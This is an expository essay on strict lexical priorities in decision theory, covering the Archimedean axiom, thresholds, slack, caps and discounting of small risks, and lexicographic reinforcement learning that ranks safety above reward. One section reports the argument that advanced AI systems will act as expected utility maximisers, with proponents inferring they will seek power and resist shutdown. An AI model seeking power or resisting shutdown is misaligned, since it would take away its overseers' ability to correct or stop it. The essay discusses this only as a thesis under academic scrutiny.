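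Stefánsson replies, following Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, that people's taking such risks doesn't show that refusing them would be irrational, and that those who go back for the note may not think of the possibility of death. The example is evidence of what most people prefer, but it doesn't establish what rationality requires.

He also gives an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's habits. Suppose a person wants as much lifetime income as possible, and consider the incomes from zero to 100,000 pounds in steps of one pound. It seems reasonable that she would find any income as good as some gamble between the incomes one pound higher and one pound lower. It also seems reasonable that a gamble would stay equally good to her if its lower prize fell by another pound and the probability of that prize shrank enough to compensate. Repeating this step until the lower prize is zero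 gives a gamble between 100,000 pounds and nothing that is as good to her as a sure 99,999. To reject this conclusion, she has to name a particular pound whose loss no reduction in probability could make up for.

This makes strict priorities hard to defend where outcomes differ only by degrees. They are easier to defend where outcomes differ in kind, as death and a smaller income do, although even there one can often insert injuries of increasing severity between the two. Stefánsson's argument needs only the trade-offs and the transitivity of indifference. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, and also Karsten Klint Jensen, had earlier used independence to derive the full axiom from continuity between neighbouring outcomes.

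Stefánsson then looks for a compromise that lets people refuse to risk a catastrophe for a small gain but not for a large one. His example has ten ranked outcomes, the lowest catastrophic. A person accepts some chance of the catastrophe only for an improvement of at least seven ranks. She would run a small enough risk to move from the third outcome to the tenth, but no risk at all to move from the third to the ninth. He shows that this is consistent with continuity among the other nine outcomes.

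But anyone who accepts independence must reject the compromise, though Stefánsson rejects independence on other grounds. Suppose someone would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for a million pounds, and values five pounds as much as a 1 in 200,000 chance of a million. Independence lets us multiply the two probabilities, so she should also accept a risk of about 1 in 2 billion for five pounds. If ordinary gains are comparable with one another, she must accept some risk of death for every one of them or for none, however large. Stefánsson finds it too extreme to refuse every risk of catastrophe even for an arbitrarily large improvement.

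Opponents of the axiom find its demands extreme in the other direction. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, points out that under the axiom, someone who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green pair. The philosopher Larry Temkin's example is a person with a very high income who would have to accept some chance of a lifetime with no income to gain one more dollar a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxim that we should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe violates the axiom.

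The economist Marcel Richter also sees the axiom as a mathematical convenience. Chipman's position goes further, because if utility is by nature a vector, those who want a single number have to explain why enough of any one good should make up for a loss of any other. Neither view shows that violating the axiom is wise. But together with the failure of the money-pump argument, they make the axiom look less like a condition of consistency and more like a claim about which preferences are reasonable.

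### Coherence and advanced AI

The same question has come up in a debate about whether future AI systems will behave like expected utility maximisers. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* presents an argument that they will, inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roughly, an AI that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to exploitation, and a sufficiently advanced AI will avoid exploitation, so it will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Proponents of the argument often also infer that such systems will seek power and resist being shut down.

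Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the case through examples. In one, a hospital administrator called Robert divides a budget between treatments for different patients. Yudkowsky argues that either Robert can be viewed as giving ten-year-olds and seventy-year-olds some consistent relative value, or he could rearrange his spending to save more of one group without saving fewer of the other.

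Strict priorities provide a counterexample if the relative value has to be a positive, finite number. Suppose that spending a share s of the budget on children saves 100√s of them on average, and that spending the rest on old people saves 100√(1 − s). The possible results lie on a quarter of a circle, like the edge of the disc. If Robert puts children strictly first, he spends everything on them and saves 100 children. Moving one ten-thousandth of the budget to old people would save one of them and 0.005 fewer children, a ratio of 200 to 1. Moving one millionth would save 0.1 old people and 0.00005 fewer children, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. The ratio grows without limit as the amount moved shrinks, so no finite value explains his choice. A value of zero for old people doesn't fit either, because he would save one if doing so didn't reduce the number of children saved. Yet he wastes nothing, since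 any other division of the money would save fewer children. With a short list of indivisible options, like the one in the essay, some large enough finite value would reproduce his choices.

Yudkowsky's preferences may violate the axiom. *VNM expected utility theory* quotes him as saying that he loves life "without limit or upper bound", and that he would not trade an 80 percent chance of living forever for a slightly higher chance of any finite lifespan, however long. If his utility for finite lives grows without bound, no real number is high enough to be the utility of living forever. If his utility for finite lives is bounded, an ordinary utility function can represent the preference by setting the utility of living forever far enough above the bound.

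Other contributions assume the axiom without arguing for it. *Money pumping*, another forum essay, calls continuity "a technical assumption" and proves its results about pumps for agents who already satisfy it. Thornley criticises Omohundro's 2007 paper for ignoring continuity while claiming to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. In a comment on Thornley's essay, a critic offers a small theorem about pumps to show that coherence theorems exist. The theorem assigns every pair of possible worlds a real number, the amount of money the agent would pay to move from one to the other. The critic acknowledges that this assumes completeness. It also excludes strict priorities, because no such number exists for an agent that would pay any sum to avoid ruin.

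A commenter on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* objects that most critics have the wrong theorem in mind. Yudkowsky never mentions the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and the commenter doubts that it counts as a coherence theorem. The commenter thinks the important theorems are those that derive both probabilities and utilities from avoiding waste, such as the complete class theorem. But the disc shows that this theorem also allows strict priorities when options vary continuously.

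Thornley mainly challenges completeness, not continuity. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Such an agent isn't indifferent, since if it were, the extra dollar would break the tie. An exploiter could try to get it to trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Thornley replies that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. He argues that if the agent knows what offers are coming, this policy protects it from every pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. Since Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, they would then fail too.

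The two gaps in the argument have different consequences. Without completeness, an agent may be unable to compare many of its options, and its choices may depend on what it has turned down before. If only the Archimedean axiom fails, the agent still ranks every lottery and still pursues its first priority by maximising an ordinary expected utility. Predictions that an AI system would seek resources or avoid shutdown to serve its goals would apply to that first priority just as they apply to a single utility function. Without the axiom, however, the agent can have a goal that no amount of anything else can outweigh.

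*VNM expected utility theory* argues that an agent with lexicographic utilities would hardly ever behave differently from an ordinary expected utility maximizer. An agent with two levels should consult the second only when it can't tell its options apart on the first, and until then it should "keep thinking" about the first. The paper's most plausible case of the second level mattering is someone with seconds left to bid in one of two online auctions for socks, who hasn't been able to work out which colour gives a better chance of immortality, their first-level goal. Lower levels could matter more often only if the agent ignored some first-level differences that it can detect.

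## Small probabilities, thresholds and slack

In practice, two options hardly ever tie exactly on the first level. Going out and staying at home, for example, both carry some chance of a fatal accident, and the two chances are almost never equal. Someone who puts survival strictly first would therefore make nearly every decision by comparing tiny risks, not by considering money or comfort.

Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a short drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Suppose a death counts as −1 on level one, a headache counts as −1 on level two, and the drive has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. Driving has the vector (−0.0000001, 0) and staying at home has (0, −1). An agent who gives lives strict priority over headaches stays at home, and would do so even if the drive could cure a billion headaches. Many people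 who accept the priority would still make the drive.

Ties can occur in simple models. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, every dangerous step carries the same 0.1 chance of an unsafe outcome. From one starting point, two routes are equally safe, and the agent takes the one with more reward. If the chances were estimated from accident records, they would differ slightly from step to step, and the agent would choose the safer route regardless of reward.

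### Absolute duties under risk

Moral philosophers face the same difficulty with absolute duties, which hold whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what such a theory requires of someone who isn't sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In their main example, a skier endangers several other people, and one doesn't know whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Someone who thinks it absolutely wrong to kill an unintentional threat needs to know how sure they must be that the danger is intentional before they may kill the skier.

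Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every view on which some reason outweighs any quantity of a lesser good. He considers three ways to treat an act that has a probability p of going against the higher reason:

1. Zero tolerance: any p above 0 rules the act out, however much of the lesser good it would produce.
2. Maximal tolerance: only p = 1 rules it out. Otherwise enough of the lesser good can justify it.
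3. A threshold: p above some level t rules it out, and p below t doesn't.

The higher reason becomes irrelevant under maximal tolerance, because almost nothing is certain, and overrides all other reasons under zero tolerance. For example, with zero tolerance, an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid every act, because any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten.

Hausner's agent avoids that last result, because it minimises the chance of a violation and so always has a best option. But strict priority still makes the agent spend its whole budget on its top priority. Huemer illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if given enough training and money, so a donor who applied Parfit's view with zero tolerance would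 give everything to art and nothing to people whose lives are barely worth living.

Some absolutists might reply that their duties concern their own intentions, which people can be certain about. One version of the doctrine of double effect forbids intentional harm to the innocent but sometimes allows harm that one foresees without intending it. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but he may know that he doesn't intend to kill them. Huemer answers that the pilot again faces a probability of violating his duty if he intends to harm a particular person who may or may not be innocent. The doctrine could be read as forbidding only harm that the agent intends as harm to an innocent person, but then it would not forbid a pilot from bombing a city to frighten the enemy into surrender, since his plan would work equally well if everyone in the city were a soldier.

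That leaves thresholds, or some other way of letting small risks through.

### Why a repair has to break an axiom

Suppose an agent judges options only by their probability of safety and their expected reward, and will give up 0.008 of safety for 5 units of reward. It then prefers (0.992, 5) to (1, 0). A lottery that yields (0.2, 500) with probability 0.01 and (1, 0) otherwise has a safety probability of 0.002 + 0.99 = 0.992 and an expected reward of 5, so the agent prefers the lottery to (1, 0). By independence, it must also prefer (0.2, 500) to (1, 0), which means accepting an 80 percent chance of disaster for an expected reward of 500.

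An agent of this kind that accepts small risks for a reward but refuses large ones whatever the reward must violate completeness, transitivity or independence. Strict priority satisfies all three axioms by ruling out the small risks too. It gives each option a fixed vector that doesn't depend on what else is available or on how the outcomes are described, and a plan that is best before a coin toss is still best after it. Repairs that allow only small risks lose at least one of these properties. The rest of the section tests these repairs one at a time.

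### Slack

The most direct repair is slack, a tolerance within which the agent ignores differences in safety and lets reward decide. Take three options with these values for safety and reward:

A = (1.000, 0), B = (0.992, 5), C = (0.984, 10).

The table shows what five rules select, each with a tolerance, cap or rounding unit of 0.01.

| Rule | From A, B and C | From B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | A | B |
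| Slack between each pair | None, because each loses to another | C |
| Slack from the safest available option | B | C |
| Cap of 0.01 on risk | B | B |
| Safety rounded to the nearest 0.01 | A | B |

If the slack applies to each pair separately, the agent prefers B to A, because their safety differs by only 0.008 and B has more reward. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But A is safer than C by 0.016, which exceeds the slack, so the agent prefers A to C. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. A seller could exploit them with the money pump that Gustafsson used on the professor. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky called rules of this type "lexicographic semiorders" and found similar cycles in some people's choices between gambles.

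The cycle arises because small differences add up. Being too close to tell apart isn't transitive, since A can be close to B and B close to C while A is far from C. One can try to avoid the cycle by leaving options unranked when their safety is too close to tell apart. The agent's preferences are then incomplete, and reward, the second level, still doesn't decide between A and B, so it has no more effect than before.

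A different rule, which some planning algorithms use, measures slack from the safest available option. The agent finds the highest available safety, discards every option more than 0.01 below it, and picks the one with the highest reward from the rest. With all three options available, it discards C and chooses B. Without A, the highest safety is 0.992, so C is within the tolerance and the agent chooses C. No cycle occurs within a single choice, but no complete and transitive ranking yields both choices, because it would have to put B above C and C above B. Anyone who can add options to the menu can therefore move the agent from C back to B by offering a perfectly safe but useless option that it will never take.

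### Caps on risk

A fixed standard removes the dependence on the menu. Suppose the agent counts a risk of up to 0.01 as acceptable. It ranks every acceptable option above every unacceptable one, and it ranks acceptable options by reward and unacceptable options by risk. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it violates independence.

The agent prefers a riskless reward of 1 to a reward of 10 with a risk of 0.02, because that risk exceeds the cap. Mixing each option half and half with a riskless reward of zero reverses the preference. The first mixture has an expected reward of 0.5 and no risk, while the second has an expected reward of 5 and a risk of 0.01, which the cap allows. Suppose the agent gets to choose only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise gets nothing. Before the toss it plans to take the reward of 10, but once the coin has landed heads it takes the reward of 1. The money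 pump for independence exploits this kind of reversal.

The cap doesn't restore the Archimedean axiom either. Suppose two options both carry a risk of disaster exactly at the cap of 0.01, and the first has a reward of 10 and the second a reward of 1. The first is better than the second, and the second is better than certain disaster. But mixing the first with any chance of certain disaster, however small, takes it over the cap and makes it worse than the second.

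It also matters whether a cap applies to each act separately or to several acts together. If it applies to each act separately, the agent may take two independent risks of 0.008. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.992², or about 0.0159, which is over the cap. After a hundred such acts it is about 55 percent. Environmental regulators face this problem when they approve chemicals one at a time. Under the precautionary principle, they should guard against severe harm even when the harm is uncertain, and *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a way to state this in decision theory. If regulators applied the principle with a cap on each chemical, they could approve every chemical on a list even though they would reject the combined risk.

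Huemer uses such cases against threshold views. His principle, Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong, is that if it is appropriate to do X whether or not one does Y, and appropriate to do Y whether or not one does X, then it is appropriate to do both. The phrase "whether or not" excludes cases where, for example, cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. If "appropriate" means at least as good as the alternative, an agent with a complete and transitive ranking of the four combinations can't violate this principle. When its conditions hold, doing both is at least as good as doing only X or only Y, and each of these is at least as good as doing neither. So no such ranking produces a cap on each act.

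A duty to bring something about leads to the opposite failure. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 and two struggling artists who need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold. Either gift alone would be a mistake, because poverty relief would do more good, but the two together have a chance above the threshold, so the donor should make both.

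The natural reply is to cap the total risk of everything an agent does, so that someone who has already taken one risk may not take a second. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 100,000. A million convictions near this limit would punish about ten innocent people, and almost certainly at least one. A cap on the total risk would therefore forbid nearly any criminal justice system in a large society. If the total includes what other juries have done, the standard of proof rises with every trial held anywhere. If it doesn't, two jurors on the same case may need different standards. Under a 5 percent cap, a juror who once helped convict someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might now have to be 99 percent sure, while a new juror would have to be only 95 percent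 sure.

Another version caps the risk to each person instead. A justice system that punishes some innocent people every year still imposes only a small risk on any one innocent person. In Huemer's counterexample, the cap is 10 percent and a soldier has three ways to end a just war, each of which would save many more lives than it would take.

- He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
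- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10 percent chance that all of them are innocent and a 90 percent chance that all are enemy combatants.
- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

The cap forbids only the first. Destroying a city is certain to kill a million innocent people, but no one person has more than a 10 percent chance of being killed.

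### Rounding and ignoring small probabilities

Nobody can estimate the risk of a drive to ten decimal places, which suggests rounding probabilities before comparing them. Rounding keeps completeness and transitivity, because each option has a fixed rounded safety and a fixed reward. Like the cap, it violates independence. An agent who rounds to the nearest 0.01 prefers (0.996, 0) to (0.994, 5), because their safety rounds to 1.00 and 0.99. Mixed half and half with the riskless option (1, 0), they become (0.998, 0) and (0.997, 2.5). Both now round to 1.00, so the agent prefers the second. Rounding also ignores the difference between 0.9949 and 0.9851 but treats the much smaller one between 0.996 and 0.994 as decisive, because only the smaller one crosses a rounding boundary.

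Many philosophers prefer to ignore small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this strategy discounting and cites eight earlier works that use it to let absolute duties guide choices under risk. One of them, *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bjorndahl, London and Zollman 2017), starts from the Kantian idea that persons and things have different kinds of value. Respecting that difference seems to rule out any risk to a person's dignity for material benefit. The paper introduces a notion of morally insignificant risk, within a framework meant to let people accept some risks to dignity without giving up the core Kantian commitments.

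Martin Smith works out discounting for vector utilities. For each act, the agent discards outcomes whose probability is below a threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. The agent then compares the acts' expected utilities level by level. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, the fatal accident is discarded, so the drive gets the vector (0, 0) and beats staying at home at (0, −1). Smith concludes that the drive is permissible but not required, since the agent may also take the tiny risk into account. He argues that discounting is more than a shortcut for people with limited time, because even an ideal agent who treats the drive as a matter of life and death will overlook the value of curing a headache.

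But the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose the agent can offer the friend a pill from a pile of 10 million, of which ten are poisonous and the rest are painkillers. If "the friend is poisoned" is a single outcome, its probability is 1 in a million and the agent must not offer a pill. If taking each poisonous pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the agent discards all ten and may offer a pill.

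Smith considers two ways to divide outcomes. The first groups outcomes that have the same utility. If the ten pills would each kill one person, they count together and the act is forbidden. If the first would kill one person, the second two and so on up to ten, they count separately and the act is permissible, although more lives are at stake. The second way divides outcomes as finely as possible. Each of the 10 million pills then gives a separate outcome below the threshold, so the agent discards all of them and the act has no expected utility.

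Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance about risk, and he anticipates this last problem. According to Smith, Lee-Stronach proposes to discard an outcome only if it is improbable relative to the act's most likely outcome, which always leaves at least one. But the way outcomes are divided still matters. If every pill is a separate outcome, all are equally likely, so the agent discards nothing and the poison counts. If the painkillers form one outcome and the poisonous pills form ten, each poisonous pill is about 10 million times less likely than the painkillers, and the agent discards them all. Strict priority avoids this problem because the risks of the ten pills add up to the same total as when they are treated as one outcome.

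Discounting also interferes with learning. Suppose an act has three possible outcomes with probabilities 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the agent ignores the third because the threshold is 0.001. The agent then learns that the first outcome didn't happen, which raises the probability of the third to 0.01, ten times the threshold. An agent that updates only the probabilities it kept still gives the third outcome zero. Smith's agent goes back to the full evidence and counts the third outcome, but it may then reject a plan it judged best before learning anything. Moving the third outcome to the second level of a ranked list of beliefs would not help, because after the news it would still be infinitely less likely than the second outcome, although its probability on the full evidence is 1 percent.

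Smith's own solution uses a second measure of risk, normic risk, to decide which outcomes to ignore. Normic risk depends on how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. A fatal accident on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need some explanation, such as brake failure, but drawing a poisonous pill at random from the pile would need none. Abnormality has numerical ranks, and the rank of "X or Y" is the lower of the ranks of X and Y, so dividing an outcome into parts can't make all the parts more abnormal than the whole. The agent ignores outcomes that are abnormal enough and uses ordinary probabilities for the rest.

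This agent may make the drive but must not offer a pill, even if only one of the 10 million pills is poisonous and the chance of a death is the same as on the drive. Its preferences therefore no longer depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, so it escapes the argument from independence. The rule for "X or Y" causes a separate problem when risks accumulate. If each of 10 million drives carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a death, the chance of at least one death is about 63 percent. But by this rule, if a death on any single drive is abnormal enough to ignore, so is a death on at least one of them. The agent may therefore ignore a death that is more likely than not.

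### Putting a price on the first priority

Huemer advises giving up strict priority and keeping the Archimedean axiom. If a sure violation of a duty has the finite weight W, a violation with probability p has the weight p × W. Rights and justice can still be so important that only extreme circumstances outweigh them. In the driving example, a 1 in 10 million risk of death is worth taking to relieve one headache only if a death counts for less than 10 million headaches. Anyone who justifies the drive this way has to accept that enough headaches would outweigh a certain death, which those who believe in the priority of lives deny.

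Smith mentions a way to avoid that conclusion with ordinary real-valued utilities, though he doesn't adopt it. Suppose that one headache has a disutility of 1, two have 1.5, three have 1.75, and so on, so that no number of headaches reaches 2. If a death has a disutility of 2,000, no number of headaches outweighs a death, or even a 1 in 1,000 chance of one. But the drive has an expected disutility of only 0.0002, so it is well worth making for one headache. All four axioms hold, and the argument from independence doesn't apply, because the disutility of several headaches is no longer the sum of their separate disutilities.

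As Smith points out, the drawback is that different people's wellbeing then counts differently. If thirteen other people have incurable headaches, curing the friend's headache reduces the total disutility by only about 0.00012, which is less than the drive adds, so the friend should go without painkillers because strangers are in pain.

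## Safety ranked above reward in sequential decisions

A robot or software agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next. If it puts safety first, it has to apply that priority to whole courses of action, because the risks may be spread over many steps. The standard model of such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from experience which actions work best. Researchers in this field usually assume that a single number per step can express any goal.

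### Markov decision processes and the reward hypothesis

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state and the reward that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1.

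If there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, one policy is best from every starting state. It can be stationary, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic, meaning that it never randomises. To find it, one computes the Q-value of each action in each state, which is the expected discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. In each state, the policy picks an action with the highest Q-value there.

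The computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, meaning a single number per step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals fit this description. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth condition. Roughly, if the same transition t (an observation and the action that follows it) comes before two different histories, the preference between them must shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. All five conditions hold if and only if there are rewards r and discounts γ such that

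u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where t·h is the history h with t placed in front.

Some goals violate the fifth condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks no reward based on the current state and action works. In one example, an agent passes through two states and should take a different action in each. The right action in the second state depends on the action taken in the first, so no reward for the second state alone can be correct. The problem disappears if the state includes a record of the earlier action. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example with three parallel paths along a cliff, where no single discount factor fits a set of values that seem reasonable. This is a reason to let the discount depend on the transition, as Bowling and colleagues do.

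Strict priorities violate the Archimedean axiom, and keeping a record of the past doesn't change that. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals whose parts are all comparable and commensurable.

### Vector rewards

Shakerinava and colleagues drop the Archimedean axiom and replace the fifth condition with a weaker one, memorylessness. It requires that placing an event e in front of every sequence either leaves all preferences between lotteries over sequences unchanged or makes the agent indifferent between all of them. The second case covers events that end the process, after which nothing matters. Their theorem states that completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness hold if and only if the agent has a vector utility of some finite length d with

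u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)·u(τ).

Here τ is the rest of the sequence, r(e) is a vector with one reward per level, and Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the discount factor. Γ(e) is the zero matrix if e ends the process, and otherwise it is lower triangular with positive numbers on the diagonal.

The proof uses the rule for changing the units of a vector utility. If e leaves preferences unchanged, the utility of τ and the utility of e·τ both represent the same ranking of what comes next, so that rule relates them by a matrix and an added vector. The matrix is the discount and the added vector is the reward. With two levels, the matrix has the form

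(g₁, 0 ; m, g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ discount the two levels. The number m lets future safety affect the value of present reward on level two.

The theorem also needs to assume that d is finite, because there are infinitely many possible sequences. Suppose that only one event e can occur, so that sequences differ only in length, and that the earlier agent with infinitely many levels ranks lotteries over the lengths 0, 1, 2 and so on. Placing e in front adds 1 to every length, which changes none of the agent's preferences. The agent therefore satisfies all four conditions, but no finite vector represents its preferences. Shakerinava and colleagues assumed a finite d in their May 2025 preprint, and they describe the general case in the same terms in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS later that year.

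The problem goes away if the agent also satisfies Bowling and colleagues' condition with a fixed discount γ. The value of event e followed by sequence τ is then u(e) + γ·u(τ), so the values of single events determine the values of all sequences. With n kinds of event, the agent needs at most n levels. The two-level safety model below also avoids the problem, because its axioms directly fix the number of levels.

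### The Safety First axiom

Shakerinava and colleagues then consider an agent with one unsafe outcome, which may stand for many equally bad disasters. Their Safety First axiom requires the agent to prefer whichever lottery has the higher chance of avoiding that outcome, whatever else the lotteries offer. Among safe outcomes, the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with an ordinary utility function u′, and prefers some outcomes to others. Two levels of utility are then enough, with the vector (0, u′(o)) for a safe outcome o and (−1, 0) for the unsafe outcome. Herzberg's result is the counterpart for one incommensurably good outcome.

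A lottery that is safe with probability α, and yields the lottery p if it is safe, has the vector

(α − 1, α·u′(p)).

Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second entry as the expected utility given safety, but their formula multiplies that quantity by the probability of safety. For example, suppose a lottery has a 1/3 chance of the unsafe outcome, a 1/2 chance of x and a 1/6 chance of y, where x has utility 4 and y has utility 8. The expected utility given safety is 5, but the second entry is 2/3 of that, or about 3.33.

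When two lotteries are equally safe, they are ranked the same way by expected utility given safety and by its product with the probability of safety, but only the product is an expected utility. For example, a lottery that is safe with probability 2/3 and has expected utility 5 given safety has a product of 3.33. Mixing it half and half with a safe outcome of utility 0 halves the product to 1.67. The expected utility given safety falls to 2 rather than 2.5, because the mixture is safe more often.

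For sequences, a safe event e that doesn't end the process changes the two levels as follows:

u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ)

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe. Suppose a robot earns 5 for picking up a parcel and 10 for delivering it one step later, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of a crash on the way. Its vector is (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 9), or (−0.1, 12.6). The 5 for the pickup counts only if the robot doesn't crash, because in this model all disasters are equally bad, however many parcels the robot has already delivered.

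Disasters are also equally bad whenever they happen, so a safe event followed by a disaster must have the same value on level one as the disaster alone, which is −1. The multiplier on level one must therefore be 1, so the agent doesn't discount harm.

### When an optimal policy exists

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic decision process with finitely many states and actions has a stationary, deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. To find it, the agent first treats level one as an ordinary decision process and deletes every action that isn't optimal there. All remaining policies tie on level one, so level two is also an ordinary decision process, with fewer actions. The agent repeats this for each further level.

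The theorem assumes that every multiplier on the diagonal of Γ is below 1, so it does not cover the safety model, where the first one equals 1. The result can fail without this assumption. Suppose a robot can wait, which earns 1 on level two with a discount of 0.9, or send a warning, which ends the process and is worth 1 on level one whenever it is sent. Waiting n steps before sending the warning gives the vector (1, 10·(1 − 0.9ⁿ)), which improves as n grows. Waiting forever gives (0, 10), because the robot never sends the warning. No policy is best, and a robot that always picks the best next action waits forever.

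Discounting harm would restore the assumption, but the agent would then neglect distant disasters. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain disaster 50 steps away has the value −0.9⁵⁰, or about −0.005, so the agent would choose it over a 1 percent chance of disaster now, which has the value −0.01.

In the safety model, an optimal policy exists even without discounting harm. Let h be the lowest achievable chance of disaster from each state, so h is 1 once a disaster has happened. Call an action careful if the average of h over the next states equals h in the current state. If a policy uses only careful actions, the average of h stays constant. The chance that a disaster has happened by any given step is at most this average, so the policy achieves the lowest possible chance of disaster. The agent can therefore discard all other actions and maximise level two, where a discount below 1 guarantees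 a stationary, deterministic optimum. The waiting robot has no such guarantee because its first level rewards reaching something good, which it can postpone forever, whereas safety only requires never reaching something bad.

### Constrained processes

Engineers more often use a constrained Markov decision process, which maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total of some cost below a limit. This applies the previous section's cap on risk to a whole policy, and it can violate independence and the Archimedean axiom in the same ways. Bowling and colleagues give an example of each violation, but their second example treats a history as infeasible that must be feasible in their first.

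In a constrained process, unlike a lexicographic one, the agent may have to randomise to act optimally. Suppose a robot's chance of crashing is capped at 0.01. It can drive slowly, with no risk and no reward, or fast, with a crash risk of 0.02 and a reward of 10. The best policy is to drive fast with probability 0.5, for an expected reward of 5.

Second, the best action in a state may depend on where the robot might have started. Suppose that in another state, Y, driving fast carries the same risk of 0.02 but brings a reward of 20. If the robot is equally likely to start in Y or in the original state, X, it should always drive fast in Y and never in X. This uses the whole risk allowance of 0.01 and brings an expected reward of 10, compared with 7.5 for driving fast half the time in both states. So a robot that starts in X should drive slowly because it might have started in Y. A robot with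 strict priorities drives slowly in both states, whatever the chances of starting in each.

Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic processes satisfy and constrained ones don't. They cite a result by Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup that a slightly weaker form of independence guarantees such a policy when the process branches like a tree.

### Algorithms

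Mitten in 1974 and Sobel in 1975 developed ordinal dynamic programming, which works backwards using a preference order over outcomes instead of numerical rewards. In 1998 Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought lexicographic goals into reinforcement learning and gave conditions under which classical results, such as the existence of optimal stationary policies, still hold.

In *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) added slack, which allows a limited loss on a higher priority in order to improve a lower one, and let the order of priorities depend on the state. A warehouse robot, for example, could put safety first when people are present and speed first when they aren't.

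*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two kinds of learning algorithm. Action-value methods estimate the long-run value of each action, while policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy directly. The paper proves that both converge to lexicographically optimal policies and compares them with constrained methods on tasks with safety requirements.

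Some tolerance is hard to avoid in practice, because estimated values almost never tie. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) works through the levels one at a time, keeping at each state every action whose value is within ε of the best. Its first level can be the worst single cost along a route instead of the total, in which case the state must include the worst cost so far. Because the tolerance applies at every step, an ε of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 0.2 on the first level over 200 steps.

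Value-based methods of this kind have to list all available actions, so they don't suit an agent that chooses from a continuous range, such as steering angles. *LPPG-RL* (2025) raises this problem and also criticizes earlier policy-gradient methods for needing thresholds tuned to the scale of each reward. It uses projection instead. The gradient of an objective is the direction in parameter space that improves it fastest. Before the algorithm takes a step for a lower-priority objective, it removes the part of the step that would worsen a higher-priority one. If the reward gradient is (3, 4) and the safety gradient is (0, −1), the two conflict in the second coordinate, so the algorithm moves in the direction (3, 0), which to a first approximation leaves safety unchanged.

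Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) give an upper bound on the regret of an agent learning ranked objectives in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*. Regret is the total reward lost while learning compared with an optimal policy. The bound for the i-th objective contains the factor 1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1), where λ measures how sharply the objectives conflict. If λ is 10, the factor is 1 for the first objective, 11 for the second and 111 for the third, so the guarantee weakens quickly at lower priorities.

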